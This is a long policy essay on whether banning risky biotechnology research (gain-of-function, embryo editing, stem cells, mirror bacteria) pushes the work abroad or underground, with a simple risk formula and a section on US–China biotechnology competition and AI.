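# Banning sensitive biotechnology research: competition with China and whether the work moves elsewhere

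## Which research is restricted, and what it means for research to move

Sensitive biotechnology is biological research that governments or scientists have restricted, or propose to restrict, because of safety or ethical concerns. Certain experiments on pathogens could start a pandemic. Research on embryos raises the question of what people owe to human life at its earliest stage. Another project, not yet possible, might release an organism that no predator or immune system could control. Opponents of restrictions tend to object that a ban will push the research into a secret laboratory or a country with weaker oversight instead of stopping it, and they often name China as that country.

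Displacement means that restricted research continues elsewhere because of the restriction. How much of it occurs is a factual question, and most of the relevant cases come from four fields of biology.

### The four fields

Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old. They can multiply in the laboratory and develop into specialised cells, but not into a human being, according to the definition in the Bundestag's English text of Germany's Stem Cell Act. A stem cell line is a population of these cells that keeps dividing in culture, and a single line can supply many laboratories. Brickley's *Universities Segregate Stem Cell Research* lists Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, diabetes and spinal cord injuries as conditions the cells might help treat. Deriving a line normally destroys the embryo. The case for restricting this research rests purely on that ethical objection, since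 nobody fears that stem cells could cause an epidemic.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is routine. A review of about 7,000 papers on adding or removing biological functions, summarised in Think Global Health, found that most of the gain-of-function work did not involve the highest-risk pathogens. The dispute concerns a much smaller body of experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, the virologist Michael Imperiale estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do such work, a handful of them American. Imperiale sat on the advisory board that voted in 2012 to publish two papers on whether a lethal bird flu virus could become able to spread among people. The officials who funded the experiments behind them called the work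 vital preparation for a pandemic, while critics feared that someone might use the papers as a blueprint.

Two years later Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued from records of laboratory infections that each such study carries a small but real chance of starting a pandemic. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, one of the scientists behind the flu experiments, replied that this work had already shown why countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine. Other virologists said Lipsitch had misread the infection data, and the two sides still disagree.

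Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Ordinary gene therapy edits the cells of an existing patient, whose descendants don't inherit the change. The strongest medical case for heritable editing is to help couples who would otherwise pass a serious disease to every embryo they conceive. Such couples are very rare. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that estimated they have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, though sickle cell disease may affect thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa. Some enthusiasts care less about preventing disease than about having taller or cleverer children, which is one reason others want a limit.

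Safety is another concern. Editing often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can test only a few cells before a pregnancy begins, so a mistake could go undetected and pass to later generations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Making such babies was still illegal in the United States in September 2026, when Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* on Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

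Many molecules of life are either left-handed or right-handed. The amino acids in natural proteins are left-handed, and the nucleic acids in DNA are right-handed. Mirror bacteria do not exist, but they would be made of the opposite form of each. Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues, in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (2025), judged that building even an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts was impossible at the time, and that building a mirror one would be harder, if it could be done at all. They were responding to a December 2024 article in *Science* in which a large group of scientists, including several prominent in this area, said that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The scientists feared that such cells would multiply unchecked by predators or immune systems and devastate ecosystems. But individual mirror molecules might make drugs that the body does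 not break down, and much of the current argument is about how far towards a mirror cell research should be allowed to go.

### Kinds of restriction

People use the word "ban" for several measures that work differently. The mildest is a funding bar, which prohibits spending public money on a kind of research but leaves the research legal with other money. The best-known American example is the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a clause that Congress has attached to a spending bill every year since 1996. It bars federal health funding for research that creates human embryos, destroys them or knowingly puts them at risk. Kearl points out in *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996* that it prohibits the funding but not the experiments.

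A legal ban forbids a kind of research, or its use, no matter who funds it. Florida enacted one in 2023. The state's statute, *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited* (2023), outlaws any research in Florida that is reasonably likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, and the state health department can seek a court order to stop it. Federal policy on the same subject bars only funding, and the United States Government (2026) acknowledged in its July 2026 policy that stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. An experiment that is illegal in Florida may therefore be legal in another state if it receives no federal money.

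Legal bans also differ in what they forbid. Many countries outlaw the birth of a gene-edited child but have no rule on editing embryos in the laboratory. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), a survey of 106 countries published in *The CRISPR Journal*, found relevant policies in 96 of them. Of those 96, 75 prohibited heritable editing, but only 34 had a clear rule on laboratory research with edited embryos, which 23 prohibited and 11 allowed. The United States also treats the two activities differently. A rider to the annual budget stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial with edited embryos, which, as Undark explains, makes it effectively illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Laboratory research on edited embryos is allowed if it is privately funded.

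A moratorium is a temporary halt, voluntary or imposed, while rules are worked out. In 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and certain coronaviruses so that officials could assess the risks, and the halt ended in 2017. Scientists can also ask one another to stop, but only the wish to keep their colleagues' good opinion holds them to such a request. After He's announcement, the geneticist Eric Lander, the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, and others called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, while supporting laboratory research on embryos (*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). Knoepfler (2026) made a similar appeal in June 2026 in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*.

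The main treaty in this area is the Council of Europe's *Convention sur les droits de l'homme et la biomédecine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, which binds only the states that join it. It came into force in December 1999, and its Article 13 prohibits any intervention that seeks to change the genome of a person's descendants. The Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* notes that Germany and the United Kingdom have not joined but forbid heritable editing under their own laws. A company therefore cannot tell from treaty membership alone where it could open a clinic.

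Stem cells show why the type of restriction should matter for displacement. In 1998, two years after Dickey-Wicker, James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin created the first human embryonic stem cell line. He used private money and did not need to leave Wisconsin. In Germany, deriving a line is a crime, whoever funds it. Stafford reported in *Stem cell collaboration illegal* that a German scientist who wanted to make new lines might be able to do so legally only by leaving the country. The German law gave scientists more reason to move abroad or change subjects than the American rule did, since the American rule left them free to find another funder.

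The contrast between a funding bar and a legal ban is less clear in practice. American universities depend on federal grants, and after President Bush's 2001 policy limited federal money to existing embryonic stem cell lines, they had to keep work on newer lines separate from all federally funded work. Germany lets scientists import lines made abroad, under strict conditions. Still, the fact that little research moved under a funding bar does not prove that little would move under a legal ban.

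### How research moves

Research can move abroad by several routes, and a measure that closes one may leave the others open. The most visible is emigration, where the scientist continues the work in another country. A scientist can also stay at home and let a foreign partner do the forbidden part. German law addresses this. Officials and legal experts told Stafford that a scientist in Germany could be prosecuted even for advising colleagues overseas on new stem cell lines. The 2002 Stem Cell Act's import rules have a similar purpose. They allowed in only lines that already existed on 1 January 2002, so that German demand would not lead anyone to destroy more embryos abroad. In 2008, under pressure from scientists, parliament moved the date to 1 May 2007, according to EuroStemCell's *Regulation of stem cell research in Germany*.

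Research funding can move abroad even when the scientist does not. Business Standard (2025), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Preventive, an American company that has raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, has considered working in the United Arab Emirates because of restrictions at home. The company says it will not begin human trials until it has established safety. Such plans alone are weak evidence that research moves. A founder of another startup, Bootstrap Bio, spoke of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras, but the company ceased operations in late 2025, according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

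Research can also move without anyone or anything crossing a border, when foreign rivals see that a field is empty and enter it. One American scientist, whose coronavirus proposal a federal committee had rejected, raised this worry with Undark, asking who would do the work, and under what rules, if teams with US funding did not. Finally, the research may continue in secret in the same country. A hidden laboratory counts as somewhere else, however near it is to the old one, because inspectors and colleagues can no longer see the work.

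Research that finds a new funder and stays in the open does not count as displacement. In 2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing human embryos, none of them meant for a pregnancy. The team could not use federal money for this work. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, the funders included a research institute in Prague, a Korean fund for regenerative medicine, an American foundation and a genetic testing company. The research stayed in New York, although some of its funding came from abroad.

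### The missing comparison

Suppose that a country restricts a field and that, five years on, the field is thriving abroad. It is tempting to conclude that the restriction sent it there. But science spreads anyway, and the foreign laboratories might have grown just as fast with no restriction at all. The quantity in dispute is the displacement rate, the share of the work stopped by a restriction that reappears elsewhere because of it:

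displacement rate = (work elsewhere with the restriction − work elsewhere had there been none) ÷ work stopped at home

In an invented case, a restriction stops ten projects at home while the number elsewhere rises from 20 to 30. If the number elsewhere would otherwise have stayed at 20, all ten projects moved and the rate is 100 percent. If it would have reached 28 anyway, only two moved and the rate is 20 percent. The rate can even fall below zero, because foreign laboratories that lose their American partners and grants may do less than they would have done, say 30 projects instead of 32. Counting projects can't distinguish these cases, because the number elsewhere rises from 20 to 30 in all of them.

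This missing comparison is the main difficulty in all the evidence on displacement. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction, and the usual substitutes, such as the trend before it, are often unavailable too. Dickey-Wicker took effect before anyone had made a human embryonic stem cell line, so there is no earlier, unrestricted American record to compare with the later one. Embryo editing has the same problem. Chinese researchers have used base editing, a more precise form of gene editing, on embryos since 2017, in at least one case with a collaborator in the United States. That work might be displacement, or it might equally be what Chinese laboratories would have done even if the US government had funded embryo research all along.

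The amount of work stopped at home is also uncertain, because research can shrink without moving anywhere. When the influenza researcher Seema Lakdawala set up her own laboratory in Pittsburgh in 2015, amid new scrutiny of the field, she cut back her work with dangerous pathogens, and nothing in her account suggests that anyone abroad took it up. In Germany, Stafford's *Stem cells trickle into Germany* reported that the authorities had approved only five applications to import stem cells since the new law took effect. That could mean leading scientists were taking their work to other countries, as some people thought, or that few groups wanted the cells, or that the paperwork had put them off. Perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most contested pathogen work, so a single one opening or closing can look like a trend.

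People who disagree about restrictions often disagree about this unobserved quantity, and they fall into four broad camps. Opponents of bans want to keep the research legal and supervised at home, because they think a ban would move it to people who take less care. Those who put competition first want the United States to stay ahead of China in biotechnology, because they consider falling behind the greater danger. Supporters of restriction at home would stop the most dangerous work in their own country whatever others do, then press other governments to follow. The last group wants the leading democracies to agree on common rules and use their combined influence in science and trade to get other countries to adopt them.

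## The case against bans: research moves to secret or less careful laboratories

Jon Entine, the science writer who founded the Genetic Literacy Project, said that if American regulators try to suppress embryo editing, "it's just going to happen in places that have far less ethical constraints" (Genetic Literacy Project, 2017). Two years earlier, the Harvard geneticist George Church had written in *Nature* that a ban could "drive the practice underground to black markets and uncontrolled medical tourism". Ryan Hagemann, then at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, quoted Church with approval. In *The Coming Age of Genetic Modification, Part I*, Hagemann (2017) called the general pattern "global innovation arbitrage", meaning that money and research move to wherever the rules restrict them least.

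In May 2025, the US federal government decided to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", its name for experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, with serious consequences for society. James Giordano and Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University, a US military university, responded in *Dual use and gain-of-function research* (2025) with the clearest version of this argument about pathogen research. They argued that such limits do not bind other nations and "may facilitate opportunities for competitor and adversarial nations" to pursue the work for hostile ends.

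Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone beyond the reach of the ban wants the work done and can do it.
2. The ban moves the work there instead of ending it.
3. The new laboratory is less safe or less open than the old one.
4. The home country loses sight of the work, and influence over the people who do it.
5. So the ban raises the total risk.

### Whether the premises hold

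Many scientists outside the United States could edit a human embryo. In MIT Technology Review's *Engineering the Perfect Baby*, Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, said that any scientist with molecular biology skills and a knowledge of embryos could do it. Nessan Bermingham of the gene-editing company Intellia said in *CRISPR germline editing reverberates through biotech community* that "one cannot control what's happening in China, for example." The public in some countries may also be more willing to accept genetic enhancement. In Marginal Revolution's *Genetically Engineering Humans Isn’t So Scary* (2015), the novelist Ramez Naam cited surveys in which 4 to 14 percent of Americans supported genetic engineering for enhancement, compared with more than half of respondents in India and Thailand as early as 1994. Public support does not mean that clinics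 in those countries are ready to offer it.

Pathogen research is harder for other laboratories to take over. If Imperiale is right that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most contested work, a ban in one country leaves only a few elsewhere that could take it up, and those may be busy with their own projects. Nobody can yet build mirror bacteria, so no rival could currently complete that work if American scientists stopped.

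Opponents of bans often point out that a ban does not bind foreigners, then conclude that it sends work to them. Hagemann correctly observes that European and American prohibitions did not stop Chinese scientists from becoming, in 2015, the first to edit human embryos with CRISPR, but gives no reason to think that those scientists would have done less without the prohibitions. Giordano and DiEuliis draw the same conclusion, and offer no data to show that American limits lead anyone abroad to do more research. A government that wants a biological weapon has a motive to do the research whatever American universities do.

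Shoukhrat Mitalipov's remarks are better evidence, at least of intent. In 2017 his team at Oregon Health and Science University edited human embryos in the laboratory. Hagemann quotes him as saying that if the United States would not permit clinical trials, he "would be supportive of moving this technology to different countries". The laboratory work had stayed in Oregon, but Mitalipov was willing to move the next step, starting a pregnancy, which American law blocks.

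A government can also make it harder for research to move. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), the federal policy issued in July 2026 and cited here under the name of the health department's preparedness office, limits what federal money can fund abroad as well as at home. It bars federally funded life sciences research in designated countries of concern and restricts funding for risky work in any country whose oversight falls short of American standards. A scientist who loses a federal grant for dangerous research therefore needs another source of money to continue it in a laxer country.

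Even when research moves, it may not go somewhere less safe. A project that moves from Boston to Toronto, for example, may lose nothing in safety. Naam thought that Thailand, India or China would probably regulate genetic engineering less well for safety than the United States or Europe. Giordano and DiEuliis cite poor safety standards at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, though that doesn't settle whether American limits sent any work there. But scientists in countries known for looser rules still have regulators. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov wanted to edit embryos for couples who carried HIV or inherited deafness, and said he would ask the Russian authorities for permission first. The law professor Kerry Macintosh thought that year that they would very probably refuse.

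Research at home also carries risk. Giordano and DiEuliis themselves list the escapes of smallpox virus from a British laboratory in 1978 and anthrax from a Soviet one in 1979. Whether banned work moves to less careful laboratories probably also depends on how much skill it requires. The laboratories best able to take over difficult pathogen work are likely to be established ones with good equipment and a reputation to protect, whereas a badly run fertility clinic might be able to edit an embryo.

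Losing sight of research could matter even if there is no accident. A government that funds an experiment can set conditions, send inspectors and see the results early. Giordano and DiEuliis want an international registry of gain-of-function studies, with outside experts monitoring the work, but scientists working in secret would not sign up for either. Yet a country can press for higher standards abroad without doing the dangerous work itself. When the US health department announced the 2026 policy, it asked other countries to join in ending such research. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), a critic of the policy, nonetheless called it a step towards making the rest of the world meet American standards.

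### Opponents with other reasons

Several well-known opponents of bans do not rely on the argument that bans move research elsewhere, or rely on it only in part. Doudna is the most prominent. *CRISPR germline engineering* (Bosley, Botchan and Bredenoord, 2015) contains experts' answers to questions from *Nature Biotechnology* about editing the human germline, the cells that pass DNA to the next generation. Doudna and three colleagues replied that an international ban would not be effective "by itself", because some people would probably ignore it, and that regulation was essential. They were predicting disobedience, which is different from saying that a ban would increase the work done elsewhere.

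Doudna did not want clinics to go ahead either. A *Science* article she wrote with 17 others in March 2015 urged steps to "strongly discourage" any clinical use while society discussed the implications, according to Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015). She told TED that a global consensus was "not even remotely possible". When other scientists called for a moratorium in 2019, she said she preferred "strict regulation that precludes use" until people had resolved the scientific and ethical questions. BioEdge reported that she objected to a moratorium because it had no definite length and offered no path to responsible use. Church and two other senior scientists, David Baltimore and George Daley, objected that nobody could enforce it and that it was unclear who had the authority to end it.

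Macintosh gives three main objections in *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium*, none of which is that research would move elsewhere. She expects governments to find a temporary halt hard to lift. In 2019 Democrats on a House subcommittee dropped the budget rider that blocks trials of edited embryos, but the full committee restored it. She also fears that a moratorium would scare scientists and investors away from basic research. In that case the work would shrink instead of moving.

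Macintosh's remaining objection, that a law against creating edited children stigmatises those who are born anyway, does involve displacement. Parents already go abroad for fertility treatments that are illegal at home, and she expects some to do the same for embryo editing, at a legal clinic or on a black market. But she grants that a moratorium would "prevent many children from being born with genomic modifications", which implies that only some of these births would move elsewhere.

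Jamie Metzl, who wrote *Hacking Darwin*, puts much more emphasis on travel in *The designer baby debate could start a war*. He asks the reader to imagine leading a country that has banned embryo selection and genetic alteration. In this scenario, parents go abroad for both, talented people leave, and the country loses its competitive edge. To keep edited people out, officials would have to test everyone who entered the country and question pregnant women about their embryos, which Metzl thinks would require a police state. He worries that countries that allow editing will get ahead, but says little about whether their clinics are careless. He proposes global norms and international protocols.

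Metzl and Naam are also talking mainly about patients rather than research. A clinic in Bangkok could buy equipment, read the published papers and treat foreign couples even if no experiments moved there. Naam complains that only people who could afford the trip would benefit, and that they would face a greater risk of mishap there.

Microbiologists usually object that the American restrictions will leave the country less prepared for an epidemic. ASM said of the 2026 policy that shutting down several broadly defined categories of research would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". In December 2024, when Congress was considering a blanket ban on funding, ASM had warned that the armed forces might lose research they needed on biological warfare. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, said in Infection Control Today's *Can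 We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that ending the funding "undermines our primary defense".

Others object to how the policy is written. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who thought the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said that officials could apply it too permissively or too restrictively. In *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, Gillum (2025) wrote that vague definitions in the 2025 order that led to the policy had left laboratories considering whether to pause or restructure their programmes, including work on influenza and vaccines. In *Gain-of-Function Research Is Vital to US Innovation*, Johnson, Silberg and Matthews (2024)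 feared that loosely worded bans would catch harmless work in synthetic biology and weaken American leadership in a growing industry.

None of these critics argued that the research would reappear abroad. Some pathogen researchers do worry about this, like the coronavirus scientist who raised it with Undark, but it isn't the profession's main public argument. Proof that no research had ever moved would refute Entine's objection but not ASM's.

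### When a ban backfires

The displacement argument holds only under a condition that a little arithmetic makes exact. Take one unit of research that a ban stops at home, and call its risk 1. Let d be the displacement rate, and let r be the risk ratio, which is the risk of a unit of research at its new location divided by the risk of the same work at home. The ban removes one unit of risk and adds d units of work, each r times as risky:

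change in total risk = −1 + d × r

A ban therefore backfires only if d × r, the share of the work that moves multiplied by its relative risk in the new laboratories, is greater than 1. Suppose that 30 percent of the work moves and is twice as risky there. The change in risk is −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4, so the ban removes 40 percent of the original risk. If the work is five times as risky there, the change is −1 + 0.3 × 5 = +0.5, so the ban raises the risk by 50 percent. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

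The less research moves, the more dangerous its destination has to be before a ban does harm:

| Displacement rate | The ban backfires if the new location is more than |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 times as risky |
| 30 percent | 3.3 times as risky |
| 50 percent | 2 times as risky |
| 100 percent | equally risky |

Entine's phrase "just going to happen" implies that nearly all banned research would move elsewhere, in which case a ban would be counterproductive if the new laboratories were any less safe. If only 10 percent moved, an opponent of the ban would have to show that the foreign or secret laboratories were more than ten times as dangerous. Showing that some research moves, or that some foreign laboratories are careless, is not enough. The history of stem cell research offers the best chance to measure how much research moves.

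An average can mislead when the stopped work moves to different kinds of laboratories. Suppose the research carried a risk of 1 at home, and a ban sends 25 percent of it to laboratories that are equally careful and 5 percent to a secret one that is ten times as risky. The careful laboratories add 0.25 and the secret one adds 0.5, so the total risk still falls by 0.25, but most of the new risk comes from the secret 5 percent. Someone who counted only the visible foreign projects would miss it, so Church's fear of an underground trade deserves separate attention from Entine's fear of lax countries.

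The formula also assumes that a ban leaves existing foreign research unchanged. A ban could make that research more dangerous if foreign laboratories lose American partners who had insisted on better precautions. Suppose there are ten units of research abroad for every unit stopped at home, and losing those partners raises the risk of each foreign unit by 0.1. The added risk is then 1, which cancels the whole benefit of the ban even if no research moves. This may be opponents' strongest argument from lost influence, but it depends on the American partners having improved safety.

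### Home research also teaches others

A supporter of bans can reply that the sum so far leaves out a way in which research at home creates risk abroad. Scientists publish results and train students, and a successful experiment tells rivals that the thing can be done. If the work stops, some foreign projects that would have built on it may never begin. Call the amount prevented k units for each unit stopped at home. The change in total risk is then:

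−1 + (d − k) × r

With d at 0.3 and r at 5, the ban increased risk by 0.5. If stopping the home work also prevents 0.15 units of work abroad (k), the change becomes −1 + (0.3 − 0.15) × 5 = −0.25, so the ban reduces risk. In this example, it does so whenever k is above 0.1. A researcher should subtract k only if d counts just the projects that moved, because a d measured from the total amount of work abroad already includes this effect.

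Giordano and DiEuliis fear that a ban would help adversaries, but they also warn that those adversaries could exploit gain-of-function findings if publication were unrestricted. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, a 2017 article, describes fifteen years of American efforts to keep legitimate science from making biological weapons easier to develop, and the difficulty of predicting how someone might misuse a particular finding. According to *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, the White House justified the funding bar in its 2025 order partly by the fear that gain-of-function research could "lead to the proliferation of research on pathogens" in places without adequate safeguards. On that view, American money had been spreading the danger, and withdrawing it would reduce the work abroad.

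A ban cannot withdraw what scientists have already published, however, so it can affect only what they would have taught later. If foreign groups are close to the same result on their own, k will be small. Scientists at home also teach safer methods and develop vaccines, and a ban that ended that work could raise the risk ratio while lowering the number of projects.

### "Others will do it anyway"

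Even if someone else would certainly do the research, it does not follow that anyone should. Suppose all of it would move to laboratories exactly as safe as those at home. Then d and r are both 1, and a ban would not change the risk. Continuing the work at home would not reduce the risk either, and those who want to continue must still show that the research is worth its risk.

An opponent of bans can answer that governments are in a different position from thieves. A health minister's job is to prevent a pandemic, whichever country it starts in, and people who catch a virus are no better off because their own government had no part in the research. If a ban would raise the chance of an outbreak, that is a strong reason not to impose it. This answer works for pathogens, where what matters is the number of people who might die. It works less well for embryo research, because many supporters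 of restriction object to taking part in something they consider wrong. Germany's cut-off date for imported stem cell lines reflects that concern.

The belief that others will do the research anyway can be self-fulfilling. If American officials allow dangerous research because they expect Chinese laboratories to do it, and Chinese officials reason the same way about American ones, neither country stops, although both might prefer that nobody did the work. What others will do depends partly on policy. *Dual-use decision making*, a 2015 article on the ethics of research that can be used for good or harm, urges readers to look beyond the individual scientist to funders, courts, regulators and research communities. All of these can change the incentives of whoever would do the work if one scientist declined.

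### An argument against every safety rule?

Almost any safety rule adds time or expense, which gives somebody a reason to work where the rule does not apply. A country that requires informed consent for drug trials may lose a few trials to one that doesn't. If the possibility that research might move were enough to reject a rule, no country could justify stricter rules than the least strict place able to do the work.

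Part of the reply is that the formula counts against a rule only when d × r exceeds 1, and most businesses don't move abroad over a modest rule. The other part is that different people bear the risk. If a chemical plant moves to a country with weak rules, an explosion there harms its new neighbours, which is unjust but leaves the old ones safer. But a virus that escapes from a foreign laboratory can spread back to the country that banned the research. The displacement argument is therefore stronger for research that could cause a pandemic than for most other dangerous activities, and a person can accept it for that research without rejecting safety rules in general.

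The alternatives that opponents of bans propose would also leave some scientists or parents with a reason to go elsewhere. Giordano and DiEuliis would put all gain-of-function research on potential pandemic pathogens into laboratories with the strictest containment, with routine audits, real-time monitoring and mandatory ethical review. Macintosh would let regulators judge heritable editing on safety and efficacy alone, but would forbid a pregnancy until they had evidence that it was safe. Hagemann's description of innovation arbitrage covers regulations as well as prohibitions, so by his reasoning strict regulation would also send some work abroad.

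Their best defence is that people respond differently to a delay than to a refusal. A scientist who may get permission in three years has more reason to stay, cooperate with regulators and keep a clean record than one who will never get it. Doudna's objection to a moratorium with no path to responsible use was similar. Whether strict regulation displaces less research than a ban is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how strict the regulation is, since a rule that no laboratory can afford to meet is in practice a ban.

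### What the formula leaves out

The risk ratio fits accidents best. Deliberate misuse is harder to include because it depends on intentions, and one successful weapon could do more harm than a hundred careless experiments, so a small programme under a hostile government might outweigh all the other risks. But such a programme counts against a ban only if the ban caused or helped it, and a government that already wanted a weapon may have pursued one anyway.

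The formula also omits the benefits of the research that a ban would stop. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US government's audit agency, found that research that modifies potential pandemic pathogens has advanced knowledge of how they infect people, spread and cause disease. A ban that lowers risk by 0.4 could still be a mistake if the lost research would have produced a vital vaccine. If the work moves to a foreign laboratory instead, the risk remains. Much of the benefit also remains if that laboratory publishes its results, but a secret laboratory may never share them.

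Some people object to research for reasons other than risk. For someone who believes that destroying an embryo is wrong, destroying one in Singapore is as wrong as destroying one in Wisconsin. The equivalent of the risk ratio is then 1, and a ban would increase the total number of wrongs only if more than one embryo were destroyed abroad for each one spared at home. Others may hold that a government should not permit a serious wrong on its own territory whatever happens elsewhere, so for them the displacement rate does not settle whether to ban the research.

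## The case for staying ahead of China in biotechnology

Some American policymakers worry less about where banned research might go than about which country will lead biotechnology as a whole. They think China is overtaking the United States, and that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than most of what American laboratories might do. The fullest official statement of their case comes from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a bipartisan body Congress created to study how biotechnology affects national security.

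*Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (April 2025), the commission's main report, warned that the United States had three years to respond to China or risk "a setback from which we may never recover". It called for at least $15 billion of federal money over five years to attract more private investment in the industry. The strategy was to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". To speed up American innovation, the commission wanted a coordinating office under the president, simpler regulation, an investment fund for startups and shared plants where companies could test production. To slow China down, it wanted limits on American investment in Chinese biotechnology, export controls on some advanced equipment, and a rule to stop national security contractors from using certain Chinese suppliers.

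The report opens with an imagined crisis in which researchers in Shanghai discover a drug that nearly eliminates cancer, and Americans come to rely on it. When tensions over Taiwan reach breaking point, Beijing cuts off the supply, and crowds in the United States demand that their government abandon Taiwan. The danger in this story is dependence on a rival, not a laboratory accident or an unethical experiment.

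Later warnings were more urgent. NSCEB's staff wrote in *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (December 2025) that the three-year window was closing "far faster than anticipated". The commission's chair and vice chair said much the same in NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (February 2026), although 21 provisions reflecting its recommendations had become law by then. In *U.S. vs. China* (11 June 2026), a comparison of the two governments, NSCEB concluded that China was carrying out the commission's advice faster than the United States was.

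The United States has caused some of its own weakness in biotechnology. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) noted that the commission finished its main report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff.

NSCEB criticized moratoria as "essentially a stop-work order on innovation". It argued that scientists who have to stop without warning lose time, money and public trust, and that the United States can't accept those losses while China is advancing so quickly. But in the same chapter it asks for licensing of the highest-containment laboratories, enforced screening of synthetic DNA orders, and a single body to take over safety rules that are now scattered. The commission wants rules for dangerous research to be updated as the science advances, so that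 emergency halts aren't needed.

### What the indicators measure

The commission's figures come mainly from its April and December 2025 publications, and the newest cover early 2025:

| Indicator | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of the most-cited synthetic biology papers | 13% (2010) | 60% (2023) |
| US share of the same papers | 45% (2010) | 7% (2023) |
| Share of the world's new clinical trials launched by Chinese companies | 3% (2013) | 28% (2023) |
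| Chinese companies' share of drug licensing deals worth at least $50 million upfront | 5% (2022) | 42% (first quarter of 2025) |
| China's share of world pharmaceutical output | just over 5% (2002) | nearly 25% (2019) |

In a licensing deal, one company pays another for the right to develop or sell its drug, so the fourth row suggests that Western drugmakers now value Chinese discoveries highly. But the percentage covers only one quarter, so a few large deals could shift it.

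China also registered more clinical trials than the United States in 2024, with more than 7,100 against about 6,000. NSCEB attributed much of the growth in China's trials to reforms that began in 2015. Approval often used to take more than a year, but since 2018 a company in China has been able to start a trial if the regulator does not object within a set period. Multinational companies ran only 14.3 percent of the trials in China in 2024. Their share has risen since 2019, but Chinese companies run most of the trials, so foreign firms looking for easier rules can explain only a small part of the total.

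The evidence on manufacturing is mostly about American dependence on China. An industry survey in 2024 found that 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on Chinese contractors for at least some production. In 2025 the Chinese government announced partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants. Congress had set aside $400 million for a similar network in 2023 and 2024, but according to NSCEB, none of the three American plants announced so far was operating by June 2026.

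China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 again makes biotechnology a priority. The commission's June comparison highlights biomedicine, biomanufacturing, pharmaceuticals and brain-computer interfaces, which the plan groups with artificial intelligence and quantum computing as technologies of the future. China also intends to build a national data system covering health and other sectors, put more state venture capital into such industries, and open more of the life sciences to foreign investors. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, reads the plan differently. Its paper *China's Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation* stresses that the plan has a section on open scientific cooperation as well as one on self-reliance. On this reading, China would prefer to keep working with other countries but wants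 to be able to carry on if they cut it off.

The commission's boldest claim is that if China reaches the decisive breakthrough in biotechnology first, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up". But by the commission's own figures, China had less than a third as many of the most-cited synthetic biology papers as the United States in 2010, and more than eight times as many by 2023. If China could overtake the United States from that far behind in 13 years, it is not obvious why the United States could never do the same.

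### The link to artificial intelligence

The commission answers that artificial intelligence (AI) will speed everything up, giving a country years to respond instead of decades. Its main example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shape of a protein, usually to within the width of an atom. Scientists used to work out these shapes one at a time, often over months. The shape matters because most medicines work by fitting onto a particular protein. The commission expects later systems to learn the patterns in DNA as chatbots learned those in human language, and it expects researchers to program cells much as they now program computers.

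AI models learn from data, so the commission wants the United States to treat biological data as a strategic resource and give researchers a single public entry point to it. It fears that China already treats its data this way. A 2020 Chinese law requires companies to share biosecurity data with a national database, and BioMap, founded by the head of the technology group Baidu, says it has built the largest AI model in the life sciences. But China depends on the United States for data too, with up to 80 percent of its life science research relying on American datasets, according to an estimate cited in the June comparison.

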